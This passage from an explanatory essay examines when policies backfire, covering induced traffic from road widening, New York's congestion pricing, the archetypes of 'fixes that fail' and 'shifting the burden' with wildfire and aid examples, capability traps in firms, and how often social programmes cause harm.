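| Lorries and other commercial traffic | 19–29% |
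| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Drivers switching from other major roads | 0–10% |

The last row matters because drivers switching from other roads would have reduced traffic there. Most of the new traffic was new to the area's roads, so traffic on the side streets did not fall enough to offset the congestion on the motorway.

Road building did not cause most of America's traffic jams. In the average metropolitan area, interstate traffic more than doubled between 1983 and 2003, while lane length grew by only 12%. At an elasticity of about 1, the new lanes account for roughly an eighth of the increase in traffic. When a road is more crowded ten years after it was widened, most of the growth would have happened anyway.

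### Europe, Japan and California

Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021), in *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, repeated the exercise for 545 European cities between 1985 and 2005, using Roman roads as the instrument. Their preferred elasticity is 1.2, close to the 1.24 that an earlier study found for Japan. An elasticity of 1.2 would mean that widening backfires, but the margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 1.8, so the European data are also consistent with full cancellation, or even with a policy that keeps a third of its gain.

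Nor did they have data on speeds. Like Duranton and Turner, they measured how far vehicles travelled and inferred congestion from that.

Public transport is a harder test of the idea that traffic always fills the available space. If the idea is right, other drivers should replace any who switch to buses or trains. Duranton and Turner found that buses had no clear effect on traffic, which fits the idea. Garcia-López and colleagues found that a 1% longer railway network reduced motorway traffic by about 0.5%. They point out that buses get stuck in the same jams as cars. Their instruments were weak for the railway estimate, but if it is right, drivers who leave the road are not always replaced.

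California now uses these elasticities to judge individual projects. Caltrans, the state's transport department, says its environmental reviews assume 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. In an example from UCLA ITS, a transport research institute, the state's calculator predicts that 20 new lane-miles in the Riverside–San Bernardino area would add 100.9 million vehicle-miles a year, or about 13,800 vehicles a day on each new lane. The prediction is the same wherever in the region the lanes are built.

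This use of an average has been controversial, with some reason, because an extra lane at a bridge where three roads meet may induce a different amount of traffic from one at the edge of town. Caltrans accepts that the response varies by place and has proposed research on bottlenecks in particular. Even if the elasticity is 1 across whole metropolitan areas, some roads could still get lasting relief.

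Relief should last longest where few people would start driving because a road was widened. A city that has lost its main employer could widen a road and attract few new drivers, but it probably has little congestion to relieve. Smaller cities don't seem to avoid the new traffic, because Duranton and Turner found elasticities of about 1.1 in both the larger and the smaller half of the metropolitan areas they studied.

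### What are the extra trips worth?

A road that fills up again after widening may still be more useful than it was before, but measures of congestion don't include the benefits. The commuter who now leaves at half past seven gets another hour and a half at home, even if the traffic at that time is as slow as ever. A haulier who sends more lorries through the city presumably makes money from it.

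The benefits of the extra trips depend on how much people wanted to make them. If a small drop in the cost of driving brings out a lot of new traffic, most of those trips can't be worth much more than they cost, because a slightly higher cost had prevented them. In the 2009 working-paper version of their study, Duranton and Turner estimated that demand for driving in cities is very elastic, which implies that the gain per extra trip is small. A widening that fails to relieve congestion therefore still has some benefit, but if a government justified it by the time commuters would save, most of those savings won't last.

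A new road can also slow traffic without attracting any extra trips. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a wide section that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow section that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. Then the city connects the two narrow sections with a shortcut that takes no time to drive. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow section takes 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes on a wide one. Every driver therefore uses both narrow sections, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. This is the Braess paradox, a case in which a new road does backfire. Duranton and Turner set such cases aside as pathological.

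### Taking road space away

If new lanes attract traffic, closing lanes should reduce it. Duranton and Turner looked separately at 115 cases in which an area's interstate lane length fell by more than 5% over a decade, and found an elasticity of 0.82. At that rate, an area that lost 10% of its interstate lane length would lose about 8% of its interstate traffic. Each remaining lane would be 2% busier, compared with 11% if nobody changed their driving.

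This is weak evidence for tearing down a motorway. Duranton and Turner think that, apart from measurement error, the falls in lane length mostly reflect temporary closures. Measurement error could also create a false link, because they calculated traffic from the recorded length of the roads. If a state recorded a road as shorter than it was, both traffic and lane length would seem to fall. Duranton and Turner used the old routes to guard against this in their main estimate, but not in this one.

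### Charging for the road

Duranton and Turner concluded by elimination that pricing was the main remaining candidate for reducing congestion, but they did not test it. The reasoning is that when a driver gives up a trip because of a toll, anyone tempted to take the empty space has to pay the toll too.

The European data fit this. Garcia-López and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.9 in cities without motorway tolls and 0.3 in cities that tolled every motorway. The exact figures are uncertain, because most of these tolls existed to pay for construction, not to control traffic, and governments may have put them on unusual roads. *How can urban congestion be mitigated* (2018) reports reductions from congestion charges of 20–30% in London and Stockholm, and 10–15% in Milan and Gothenburg.

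New York began charging on 5 January 2025. Most cars pay $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street during peak hours. In the first year 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, a drop of 11%, according to figures from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, in amNewYork's *Congestion pricing*. Estimates of how much faster the traffic moved vary widely:

| Measure of speed | Change | Compared with |
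|---|---|---|
| All traffic in the zone, from Google Maps | +11% | An estimate of speeds without the toll |
| Cars on weekdays, from the MTA | +4% | Before the toll |
| Taxi trips to or from the zone | +1.4% | The same months of 2024 |

The first figure comes from Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*. The first version of their paper put the gain at 15%. That version used data up to February 2025 and compared New York with Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City’s Congestion Pricing Program*. The taxi figure is from a Regional Plan Association report described in The Straits Times' *NYC taxis and buses pick up speed with congestion pricing toll*. According to the same article, taxi speeds had been falling since 2021. If they would have kept falling without the toll, a comparison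 with 2024 understates the toll's effect. The 11% is therefore the best guide to that effect, although it depends on the other cities being a fair comparison for New York.

Cook and colleagues found that roads outside the zone also got faster, especially those leading to it, so traffic had not simply moved to the surrounding streets. In a later version of the first paper, they estimated that drivers gained at least $14.3 million a week, mostly from small time savings on trips for which they paid no toll. That estimate excludes any benefit from spending the toll revenue. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found that ambulances responded faster, with little sign of displacement to neighbouring areas.

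Congestion pricing was also hoped to make the air cleaner. The MTA claimed a 22% drop in pollution, but Spangler (2026), in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air*, reports that a city study found almost no statistically significant changes. The effect on air quality so far is best described as null.

After twenty months of the toll, traffic had not refilled the freed road space. *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), from the small data site SparkyData, finds that even fewer vehicles were entering than in the first year. However, the city's taxi-speed indicator had fallen while the state's speed figures had risen. Twenty months is also too short to tell whether people and firms will move because of the toll.

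### Why researchers could measure this

Forrester's claim about highways needs only one loop, from road space to travel time to traffic and back, and a single number describes its overall strength. States had to report the lanes and traffic on every interstate, so Duranton and Turner could estimate that number from data. The amount of road varied across hundreds of cities, partly because of old railway and exploration routes that had nothing to do with modern driving. Duranton and Turner could measure the total response without fully understanding it. Their low estimates for the four sources of new traffic add up to only a third of the increase, but the estimate of the total doesn't depend on them.

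*Urban Dynamics* offered no such number. Its housing result depends on several loops at once, and Forrester guessed the strength of each. The studies of real housing also had nothing like the old railway lines that they could use to test migration between cities.

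## Why do quick fixes let problems return?

A quick fix lets a problem return when it has a delayed side effect that makes the problem worse, as when a wider road attracts new traffic. It can also weaken people's ability to solve the problem permanently. Both effects occur in practice, but some quick fixes have neither, and the diagrams that made these patterns famous can't show which fixes have them.

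Peter Senge, who had studied with Forrester at MIT, popularised the diagrams in his management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). He described nine recurring patterns he called archetypes. Kim (2016), in *Systems Archetypes I*, credits several other people with developing them, including Michael Goodman, Jennifer Kemeny and John Sterman. According to Saybrook University's *Systems archetypes*, the group drew on Sterman's notes. Forrester had encouraged this kind of work. In 1980 he guessed that about twenty basic structures would cover 90% of the policy issues most managers face. His own attractiveness principle is now on some lists of archetypes, such as the one in Braun's *The System Archetypes* (2002).

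### Fixes that fail

Suppose a factory sends out 100 orders late each week. Its managers start moving late orders to the front of the queue, which cuts the number to 60 at once. But rushing one job means leaving another half finished, and each half-finished job makes one more order late every week until the factory finishes it. The factory finishes a fifth of these jobs each week.

This situation has two loops. In the balancing loop, late orders lead to rushing, which reduces late orders. In the reinforcing loop, rushing leaves half-finished jobs, which make more orders late and lead to more rushing. The second loop is slower because the half-finished jobs take weeks to pile up. Senge called this pattern *fixes that fail*.

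If managers keep rushing at the same rate, the outcome depends on how many half-finished jobs this adds:

| Half-finished jobs added per week | Late orders at first | After 5 weeks | After 10 weeks | Eventually | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 73 | 78 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 60 | 87 | 96 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 60 | 100 | 114 | 120 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the pile stops growing at 20, where a fifth of it equals the 4 jobs that arrive each week. Late orders settle at 60 + 20 = 80, so half of the gain remains. In the last row, the pile reaches 60 and the policy backfires. But after one week the three factories have 64, 68 and 72 late orders, so all three managers would think rushing works.

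The table leaves out how managers react when the problem returns. Suppose the managers in the last row see 120 late orders and rush twice as many. The number drops to 80 at once, then climbs to 140 as the pile doubles. If they stop rushing instead, late orders jump to 160 before falling back to 100. Because more rushing always seems to help and stopping always seems to hurt, the managers learn from experience to do the wrong thing. Forrester's claim that people push social systems in the wrong direction is most plausible in a case like this. In the first row, the same experience would lead them to a policy that works, though less well than they hoped.

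In *Simulation of Systems Archetypes*, Dowling, MacDonald and Richardson turned Senge's diagram of this pattern into a computer model in which the problem shrinks, then returns and keeps growing. They concluded that even a stronger fix fails in the long run. That conclusion depends on the numbers they chose. In one version, the problem starts at 100 units, and 88% of each unit of fix turns into side effects, which do no harm until they pass 20 units. With the same diagram but a share of 10%, the side effects would never reach 20 units and the problem would disappear for good.

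### Putting out wildfires

American fire crews stop 97–99% of wildfires before they reach about 120 hectares. A mild fire burns off dead wood, so when crews put it out, they leave fuel for a later fire that may be harder to stop. Putting out mild fires is a fix that fails if the extra fuel makes later fires damaging enough.

In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) distinguish this delayed effect from an immediate one, which they call the suppression bias. Suppose ten fires start, nine mild and one extreme, and crews can put out only the mild ones. Only the extreme fire keeps burning, so the average fire that burns is more severe, even though the crews didn't make any fire worse.

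Almost every landscape has some fire suppression, so the researchers had no real forests without it for comparison. Instead, they simulated fires under identical conditions, with and without suppression, and scored severity from 0 (unburned) to 3. The strongest suppression raised average severity by about 0.2 points and more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity. The suppression bias caused the whole increase, because the fuel was the same in both cases. Fuel build-up, the delayed side effect of suppression, also raised severity in the model, but it took about a century to raise it by the same amount.

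Suppression still reduced the total area burned in the simulations, so it didn't backfire if the goal was to burn less land. But the remaining fires were worse on average. As the simulated climate warmed, the area burned grew by 5.0% a year with suppression and 1.8% without it, so some of the benefit shrinks with time.

In the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico, more than 1,200 trees carry scars in their rings from fires they survived. Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used these scars in *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* to show that a large, mostly mild fire burned there about every three years between 1508 and 1899. The next significant fire came 78 years later. Since 1995, a quarter of the landscape has burned severely enough to kill most or all of the trees. Wion and colleagues placed burned patches like these at random on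 a map of the scarred trees. Every arrangement would have destroyed some of the sites, 38% on average. The record of scars could not have survived intact if such fires had occurred in earlier centuries.

The order of events fits the pattern, but fire crews weren't the only cause. Livestock had eaten the grass that carried mild fires, and Indigenous people no longer burned the land as often. The last large fire came 11 years before the federal government began its suppression policy in 1910. The climate has also become warmer and drier. The tree rings therefore support the claim that keeping fire out of such a forest is dangerous more strongly than the claim that firefighting alone caused the harm.

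Hanson (2026), in *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem*, disputes that the fuel explanation applies to California's giant sequoia groves. He studied groves that burned in a large fire in 2021 and found no significant correlation between the time since the previous fire and the share that burned at high severity. But he compared only eight groups, so he could easily have missed a real effect, and he gave a group of 65 hectares the same weight as one of 567. Weighted by area, his figures show high-severity fire on 13% of the land that had burned in the previous 30 years and 26% of the land that had not. This difference is suggestive at most, since it comes from a single fire and depends on the 30-year cutoff.

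Hanson's other result is better evidence that fire suppression has not backfired. At the average rate since 1910, high-severity fire would take 680 years to burn an area equal to all the groves, compared with 232–473 years before suppression. But that average includes a century with very little fire, so it may hide a recent rise.

Crews may still do better by fighting some fires than by letting them all burn. Kreider and colleagues also simulated crews that let mild fires spread and concentrated on the more intense ones they could still control. Average severity was then slightly lower than with no suppression. The researchers accept that this approach would be impractical or unsafe in some places, such as near houses.

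### Shifting the burden

A fix can also let a problem persist by undermining a better solution. Suppose children in a village are often ill. An outside charity can treat them tomorrow, while training local health workers would take years. Two balancing loops can reduce the illness, a fast one through the charity and a slow one through local training. But the charity's treatment also starts a reinforcing loop. The village feels less pressure to train anyone and its existing health workers drift into other jobs, so it needs the charity more. Senge called this pattern *shifting the burden*.

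This goes further than Forrester's compensation, because people who have only slackened their efforts can start again when the helper leaves, while here they may no longer know how. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* compares the pattern to the childhood of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. Her parents did so much for her that she learned to do little for herself until a teacher insisted that she learn. People similarly worry that workers will lose skills when AI does their tasks for them.

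Dowling and colleagues simulated this pattern too. With quick relief available, the problem fell by about 40% and stayed at that level. Without it, the problem first got worse, then almost vanished as the lasting solution took effect. The relief backfired in the long run, although it would look like a success in a before-and-after comparison. This result depends on people responding to a worsening problem by building a lasting solution. In a village with nobody to train and no money for training, withholding treatment would only leave the children ill.

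### Does outside help erode local capacity?

An experiment in rural Uganda came close to testing this. The government had recruited unpaid volunteers to visit homes with young children or pregnant women, give health advice and hand out basic medicines. A large foreign charity then introduced a similar service in randomly chosen villages. Its workers earned commissions by selling products such as soap. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, found that the results depended on whom the charity hired:

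| Village before the charity came | Whom the charity hired | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had a government health worker | That worker (about half of these villages) | Health care and infant mortality got worse |
| Had a government health worker | Someone else | Health improved |
| Had no government health worker | A new worker, sometimes probably the teacher | Health improved, but more schools closed and attendance fell |

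The charity entered randomly chosen villages but did not hire at random, so the difference between the first two rows could have other causes. The average for those two rows doesn't have this weakness. In villages that already had a government worker, the charity's arrival reduced the share of households that received care, so the aid backfired on this measure.

This matches only part of the archetype. The government lost capacity because the charity hired one of the few people who could do the job, not because the villagers came to rely on help and stopped trying. In the published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), Deserranno and colleagues report that the charity complemented government care where skilled workers were more plentiful. PDRI-DevLab (2026) found that higher allowances for work on donor projects similarly led Ugandan officials to put more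 effort into those projects and fewer hours into their regular government work.

Aid in Sierra Leone had a different result. From 2005, a programme gave 118 randomly chosen communities about $5,000 each and helped them set up committees to choose and run small projects, such as latrines and community centres. In *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023) compared them 11 years later with 118 communities that had received nothing. The communities that got the aid scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on an index of public facilities and economic activity, and 0.06 standard deviations higher on an index of local institutions, which covered things like trust and collective action.

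The second gain is tiny, but if the aid had eroded local capacity, it should have been a loss. The programme had given most of these communities little support since 2012, so their institutions were not just relying on continued aid. But the programme set out to build local capacity and let residents make the decisions, so its results don't show that a charity can safely take over a service that local people already provide.

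Removing outside help may not restore what that help displaced, at least not quickly. Under a new $2.3 billion health agreement with the United States, Uganda is moving donor-funded programmes into its public system and relying less on charities. In Health Policy Watch's *We are going to die*, health workers and patients say that HIV services and care after abortions have suffered in recent months.

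### Can an archetype be wrong?

If a city hires more police and crime rises, a believer in archetypes can call the hiring a fix that failed. If crime stays the same, they can say the police shifted the burden from a deeper solution, and if it falls, they can say the side effects haven't arrived yet. The diagrams fit any of these outcomes because they don't specify the length of the delay or the strength of the side effect. Even people who teach archetypes find them hard to apply. In *Applying Systems Archetypes*, Kim and Lannon (2016) describe groups who spend an hour trying to match a problem to an archetype and end up with tangled diagrams.

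Lane made the main criticism of archetypes from within system dynamics in *Can We Have Confidence In Generic Structures?* He argued that they are only analogies that may "feel right", because nobody has to simulate them. Users look at the arrows and predict the system's behavior in their heads. Forrester wanted computers to replace this kind of guesswork, and people did badly at it even in the department-store task.

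A simulation that reproduces the story of a failed fix may still have the wrong cause. Dowling and colleagues built two different models of fixes that fail, both of which reproduced Senge's story, and they couldn't say which was better. If a model uses measured numbers, its predictions can at least be shown to be false. For example, if a consultant says that rushing orders adds 12 half-finished jobs a week and a count finds 4, the consultant was wrong to predict a backfire. Lane thought archetypes were still useful for getting a group to talk about feedback, which is reasonable if someone then measures the effects.

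Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish a real case from a good story:

- A comparison with similar places that didn't use the fix. Chance provided this in Uganda, while researchers studying wildfire have had to rely heavily on simulation.
- A direct measurement of the side effect, such as dead wood per hectare or the number of local health workers. It should grow after the fix begins and before the problem returns.
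- A larger side effect where people use more of the fix.
- An estimate of how much the side effect adds to the problem, since a real side effect may cancel only a small part of the gain.
- A delay stated in advance, so that people can't explain away a lasting success as a failure that hasn't happened yet.
- For shifting the burden, evidence that local capacity is lower than it would have been without the help, and that the problem gets worse when the helper leaves.

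## Why do lasting improvements often make things worse at first?

Lasting improvements often make things worse at first because they take time and money away from current work, while most of their benefits come later. The opposite happened at the factory that rushed its late orders, which got quick relief and then relapsed. But an early decline is hard to interpret, because bad policies also make things worse. To tell the two apart, people need to forecast the effects in advance and measure whatever the policy is supposed to build up.

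### Working harder or working smarter

A manager whose factory misses its targets can get people to work harder, with overtime or a faster line, or to work smarter, by maintaining machines, training staff and finding out why parts come out defective. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies to explain why companies so often choose harder work. An extra hour of production immediately adds an hour's worth of output, whereas an hour spent removing the cause of a defect takes longer to show results but can make every later hour more productive.

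They treat a company's capability, meaning how much it can produce per hour of work, as a stock. Improvement work adds to it, while wear, staff turnover and outdated methods drain it. A small example with invented numbers shows what follows. Let C be capability and s the share of working time that people spend on improvement:

output = C × (1 − s)

yearly change in C = 200s − C/5

At s = 0.1, improvement adds 20 units of capability a year. If C is 100, it also loses 20, so it stays at 100 and output stays at 90. The table gives the yearly rate of output if managers change s:

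| Time since the change | s raised to 0.2 | s kept at 0.1 | s cut to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 1 year | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| 2 years | 106 | 90 | 67 |
| 5 years | 131 | 90 | 37 |
| 10 years | 149 | 90 | 14 |

Doubling improvement time immediately cuts output from 90 to 80. Output passes 90 again after about eight months and eventually approaches 160. Stopping improvement raises output from 90 to 100, but it falls below 90 after about six months. By the end of the first year, decay has removed 18 units of output, compared with the initial gain of 10. The offset share is therefore 1.8, which means the policy has backfired.

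A manager judged on the first year's total output would rank the three policies in the reverse order of their long-term benefit. Over that year, the factory produces 87.5 units if it doubles improvement time, 90 if it changes nothing and 90.6 if it stops improving.

### The capability trap

In many workplaces nobody chooses s, the share of time spent on improvement. It is whatever is left after people meet their production target. Suppose the target in the example is fixed at 90. A small difference in starting capability then determines whether capability grows or shrinks. If it starts at 101, production takes 89.1% of people's time, and the remaining 10.9% adds 21.8 units of capability a year while 20.2 wear away. Capability grows, which frees more time for improvement. If it starts at 99, the time left over adds only 18.2 units while 19.8 wear away, so capability shrinks and leaves less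 time for improvement the next year.

Repenning and Sterman call the downward path the *capability trap*. Pressure for output crowds out maintenance and learning, so capability falls, and the shortfall creates more pressure.

Managers could escape if they recognised the cause, but what they see leads them to blame the workers. Suppose a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each person and demands more effort. People find two hours by taking shorter breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that each person had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the true figure. When capability later declines, the manager has no reason to connect this with a decision made months ago, and it looks as if people are slacking again.

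Workers make the mistake harder to correct by hiding their shortcuts. At one company Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone concealed defects and hoped someone else would have to admit to a delay first. When managers discover the shortcuts, they trust the staff less and monitor them more closely.

This account of bad intuition is more specific than Forrester's. Managers correctly believe that pressure raises output, but they misunderstand why, and the early results reinforce their misunderstanding.

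### What happened in real plants

In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) compared two programmes led by the same executive at an American carmaker's electronics division. They conducted 64 formal interviews and checked them against company records where they could.

One programme aimed to move products through the factories faster. A sample product spent 18 days in the plant, and workers were adding value to it for only 0.5% of that time. Between 1988 and 1995 the average time in the plant fell from about 15 days to less than one. The division no longer needed two of its five planned new plants.

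The other programme gave engineers a new way to develop products and was supposed to raise their output by 50% in two years. But they had to learn it on top of their normal work, at first on computers too weak to run the new software. The shared library of designs they were meant to reuse was nearly empty. Most of the promised changes to working practice didn't happen, and none of the engineers interviewed thought the programme had materially changed their job. The engineers blamed a lack of time, while managers blamed a lack of discipline.

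The contrast fits the theory, but the researchers built the theory from these two cases, which they chose because one was a striking success and the other a failure. The successful programme also had no obvious early decline. At its pilot plant, the time a product took to make fell by more than half in the first year.

Chemical plants are a better comparison. In 1991 DuPont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment was available 10–15% less of the time. Cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, so more machines broke down and mechanics spent their time on repairs. A team under Winston Ledet, a DuPont manager, turned a system dynamics model of this problem into a role-playing game. In the game, planned maintenance raises costs and takes machines out of use before its benefits appear.

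By the end of 1993, plants that had adopted the programme had cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants had risen by 7%. Pump reliability was also improving faster at the plants that had adopted the programme. But the programme depended on willing staff, so the plants that adopted it early may already have been better run.

Ledet later took the game to BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, where maintenance costs followed the predicted path, rising by 30% in the first six months. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. The refinery estimated that the programme, which cost $320,000 a year, brought a total benefit of $43 million a year. BP had announced that it would close the refinery, but another company bought it in 1998 and kept it open. These figures come largely from people involved in the programme, and there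 was no similar refinery for comparison.

An early decline is common when improvement competes with production, but some good improvements pay for themselves almost immediately. One team at the refinery spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop burning off butane, which its members had known how to do for eight years. The change saved $1.5 million a year.

The gains can also disappear. Corporate cost-cutting took people away from DuPont's programme. In *Modeling Sustainable Organizational Change* (Ledet, Monus and colleagues, 2005), some of the participants asked why the change had lasted at Lima but faded at DuPont.

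### Forrester's own university

MIT fell into the same trap with its own buildings. Lyneis and Sterman (2015), in *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, report that by 2007 the university had put off more than $1.4 billion of maintenance. Its mechanics spent over 85% of their hours responding to breakdowns and complaints. One mechanic described adjusting a system until nobody complained and then walking away, which left some buildings being heated and cooled at the same time. MIT had a large endowment and no shareholders demanding quick profits, so short-sighted investors can't explain the neglect.

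Lyneis and Sterman simulated the campus to find out what it would take to recover. They compared capability to a leaking ship, which sinks however hard the crew bails if water enters faster than it leaves. The results for three policies starting in 2010 were:

| Policy | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| $5 million a year extra for maintenance, for five years | Preventive work rises from 8% of the total to nearly 30%, then falls back |
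| $150 million a year for renewing buildings, for five years | The backlog shrinks, then grows again |
| $150 million a year for renewing buildings, until 2030 | The backlog falls to 29% of its 2010 level; preventive work reaches 42% |

The second policy cost $750 million and still failed because it ended before the buildings were sound enough for the mechanics to keep up. Adding investment in energy efficiency worsened the university's cash flow at first, but after three years the savings exceeded the extra cost. Reinvesting some of the savings made the early loss larger and longer but raised the eventual return.

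These simulated outcomes depend on the model's estimates of how fast buildings decay and how much repairs help. MIT adopted much of the advice, borrowing $1.3 billion for renewal, and some real projects have paid off. Repairs to the controls and ventilation in its biology building cost about $150,000 and saved $360,000 a year, so there was almost no early decline in that case either. Lyneis and Sterman accept that only long-term results can show whether the whole programme worked.

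### The productivity J-curve

Economists call a fall followed by a larger rise a J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson applied the idea to technologies such as computers and AI, and named the pattern the *productivity J-curve*. To benefit from these technologies, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and develop new procedures. This takes labour, but national statisticians mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are building this know-how, and too high later, when they use it to produce things that statisticians do count.

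Part of the early decline may therefore be a measurement error. In the worked example, output drops by 10 units when s doubles, but people are using the time taken from production to build capability. If an accountant could value that capability, the factory might not appear to have lost anything, although customers waiting for orders would still lose out.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues looked for the pattern among American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a 2025 study using census data for 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI lowered productivity in the short run, especially at older firms. Firms that had adopted it earlier grew faster over time, if they survived. A firm that adopted AI, declined and closed would drop out of the later comparison, making the J-curve look more reliable than it was. The data predate ChatGPT, so they are limited evidence about firms that now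 use language models for office work.

### How to tell a dip from a failure

Suppose two factories both raise s from 0.1 to 0.2. In one, the extra time builds capability as before. In the other, people spend it on useless courses, so capability stays at 100.

| Months | Output, useful programme | Output, useless programme | Capability, useful programme | Capability, useless programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
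| 0 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 84 | 80 | 105 | 100 |
| 6 | 88 | 80 | 110 | 100 |
| 12 | 95 | 80 | 118 | 100 |

Both factories produce less than their old output of 90 for more than half a year, so comparing current output with the old level doesn't distinguish them during that time. You can tell them apart sooner by looking at their capability and at whether output is recovering on schedule.

A partial recovery isn't enough either. In this example, lasting output is highest, at 250, when the factory spends half its time on improvement. If it raises that share from 0.5 to 0.6, output falls to 200, then climbs, but levels off at 240. Its managers could point to years of steady progress after the initial drop, even though the policy left the factory worse off.

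Sponsors of a programme should therefore predict how deep the decline will be, what will cause it and when it will end. If they move 10% of working time to improvement, output should fall by about 10%. A much larger fall means something else has gone wrong. At Lima, the forecast would cover higher spending on planned maintenance, but not higher spending caused by more breakdowns.

The length of the delay is partly predictable. Repenning and Sterman cite Schneiderman's research on how long improvement programmes take to halve a process's defects. Halving them often takes less than a year for a simple process, such as running a machine tool, and several years or more for product development. If a machine produces 800 defective parts a month and the expected halving time is six months, it should produce about 400 a month after six months and 200 after a year. If it still produces 700 after a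 year, the programme's sponsors can't fairly ask for patience on the grounds that improvement is slow.

Early indicators have to measure capability rather than effort. Lyneis and Sterman suggest backlogs of overdue maintenance, defect rates, rework, warranty claims and tests of employees' skills. In their simulations, the share of time spent on preventive work would have been misleading. It rose quickly under the five-year maintenance policy, even though the backlog kept growing. Under the policy that worked, it didn't start to rise until about 2016, six years after the start, even though the backlog had been shrinking all along. At the carmaker, the engineers' shared library was almost empty, so anyone who counted the designs in it could have seen that the new process wasn't ready, long before there were finished products to judge.

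Without such forecasts, a programme's sponsors can use "it gets worse before it gets better" to excuse almost any failure. If results are poor, they can say the benefits are still coming. If managers cancel the programme, the sponsors can say the managers gave up too soon. If it runs its course and fails, they can say it was too small. The excuse is persuasive because each of these claims is sometimes true, as the MIT simulations illustrate. As a way to persuade managers, DuPont's game has the same weakness. It prepared them to tolerate an early loss by letting them play in a simulated plant where planned maintenance always paid off, and this would have made them just as patient with a real programme that was failing.

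How long to wait also depends on what is at stake. In the worked example, running a useless programme for six months loses 5 units of output, while cancelling the useful one loses 70 units a year in the long run, so an unsure manager should probably wait for better evidence. The case for waiting is much weaker when the early loss is hard to reverse, or when it falls on people who won't share in the later gain, such as tenants whose homes a city demolishes to make room for future jobs.

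## How often do social programmes backfire rather than do nothing?

Social programmes have no detectable effect far more often than they backfire. In the largest collections of randomised trials, about half to three-quarters of results are null, and where researchers counted clear harm, they found it in 3–5% of results. But most of these trials tested modest programmes, and few could have detected harm that was small, slow to appear or suffered by people outside the trial.

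### Rossi's iron law

Peter Rossi, an American sociologist who spent decades studying public programmes, thought most of them failed. Rossi (1987) proposed an "Iron Law of Evaluation", which states that the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero. Under his "Stainless Steel Law", better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. An average of zero could mean that every programme does nothing, or that half of them help and the rest do equal harm. Only the second would support Forrester's claim that policies often backfire.

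Rossi (2003), in *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, admitted that he had based the law on his impressions from reading evaluations rather than a count, and that nobody should take it seriously as originally stated. By then he had seen many programmes with real benefits, though he still thought that perhaps most credible evaluations found small effects or none. Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, similarly concluded that failures far outnumber successes.

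Rossi explained these failures differently from Forrester. He thought that programme designers often misunderstood the problem, chose an unsuitable remedy or carried it out badly. Programmes that fail for these reasons produce no gain for the social system to cancel.

### Counting the results

Researchers have since collected trials in several fields and counted the outcomes. A result is *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

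| Collection | Results | Significantly helpful | No clear effect | Significantly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School programmes, UK and US | 141 | 23% | 74% | 3% |
| Nudges by US government units | 241 | 48% | 46% | 5% |
| Nudges in academic journals | 74 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Crime programmes | 122 | 24% | 76%, including any harmful results | – |

The first row comes from *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019), which used trials from two funders that publish every result, so failures were not left out. The average programme raised attainment by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile.

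The figures for nudges come from DellaVigna and Linos (2022), *Supplement to “RCTs to Scale”*. Nudges are small changes in how an organisation communicates or presents a choice, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid bill. The crime figures come from a survey that Stevenson (2023) uses in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* to argue that most criminal justice reforms have little lasting effect.

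Even if no programme had any effect, about 2.5% of results would look significantly helpful and another 2.5% significantly harmful. Among the 141 school programmes, chance would therefore produce three or four of each. The actual numbers were 32 helpful and 4 harmful, which is strong evidence that some programmes helped and almost no evidence that any did harm. Among the government nudges, chance would produce about six harmful results, but there were 13. A few nudges probably did backfire, although some trials tested several nudges at once, so the results aren't fully independent.

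The evidence on crime programmes does not suggest a high rate of harm either. Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, examined 574 studies from 15 systematic reviews and found harmful effects in 22, or about 4%.

### What a null result can hide

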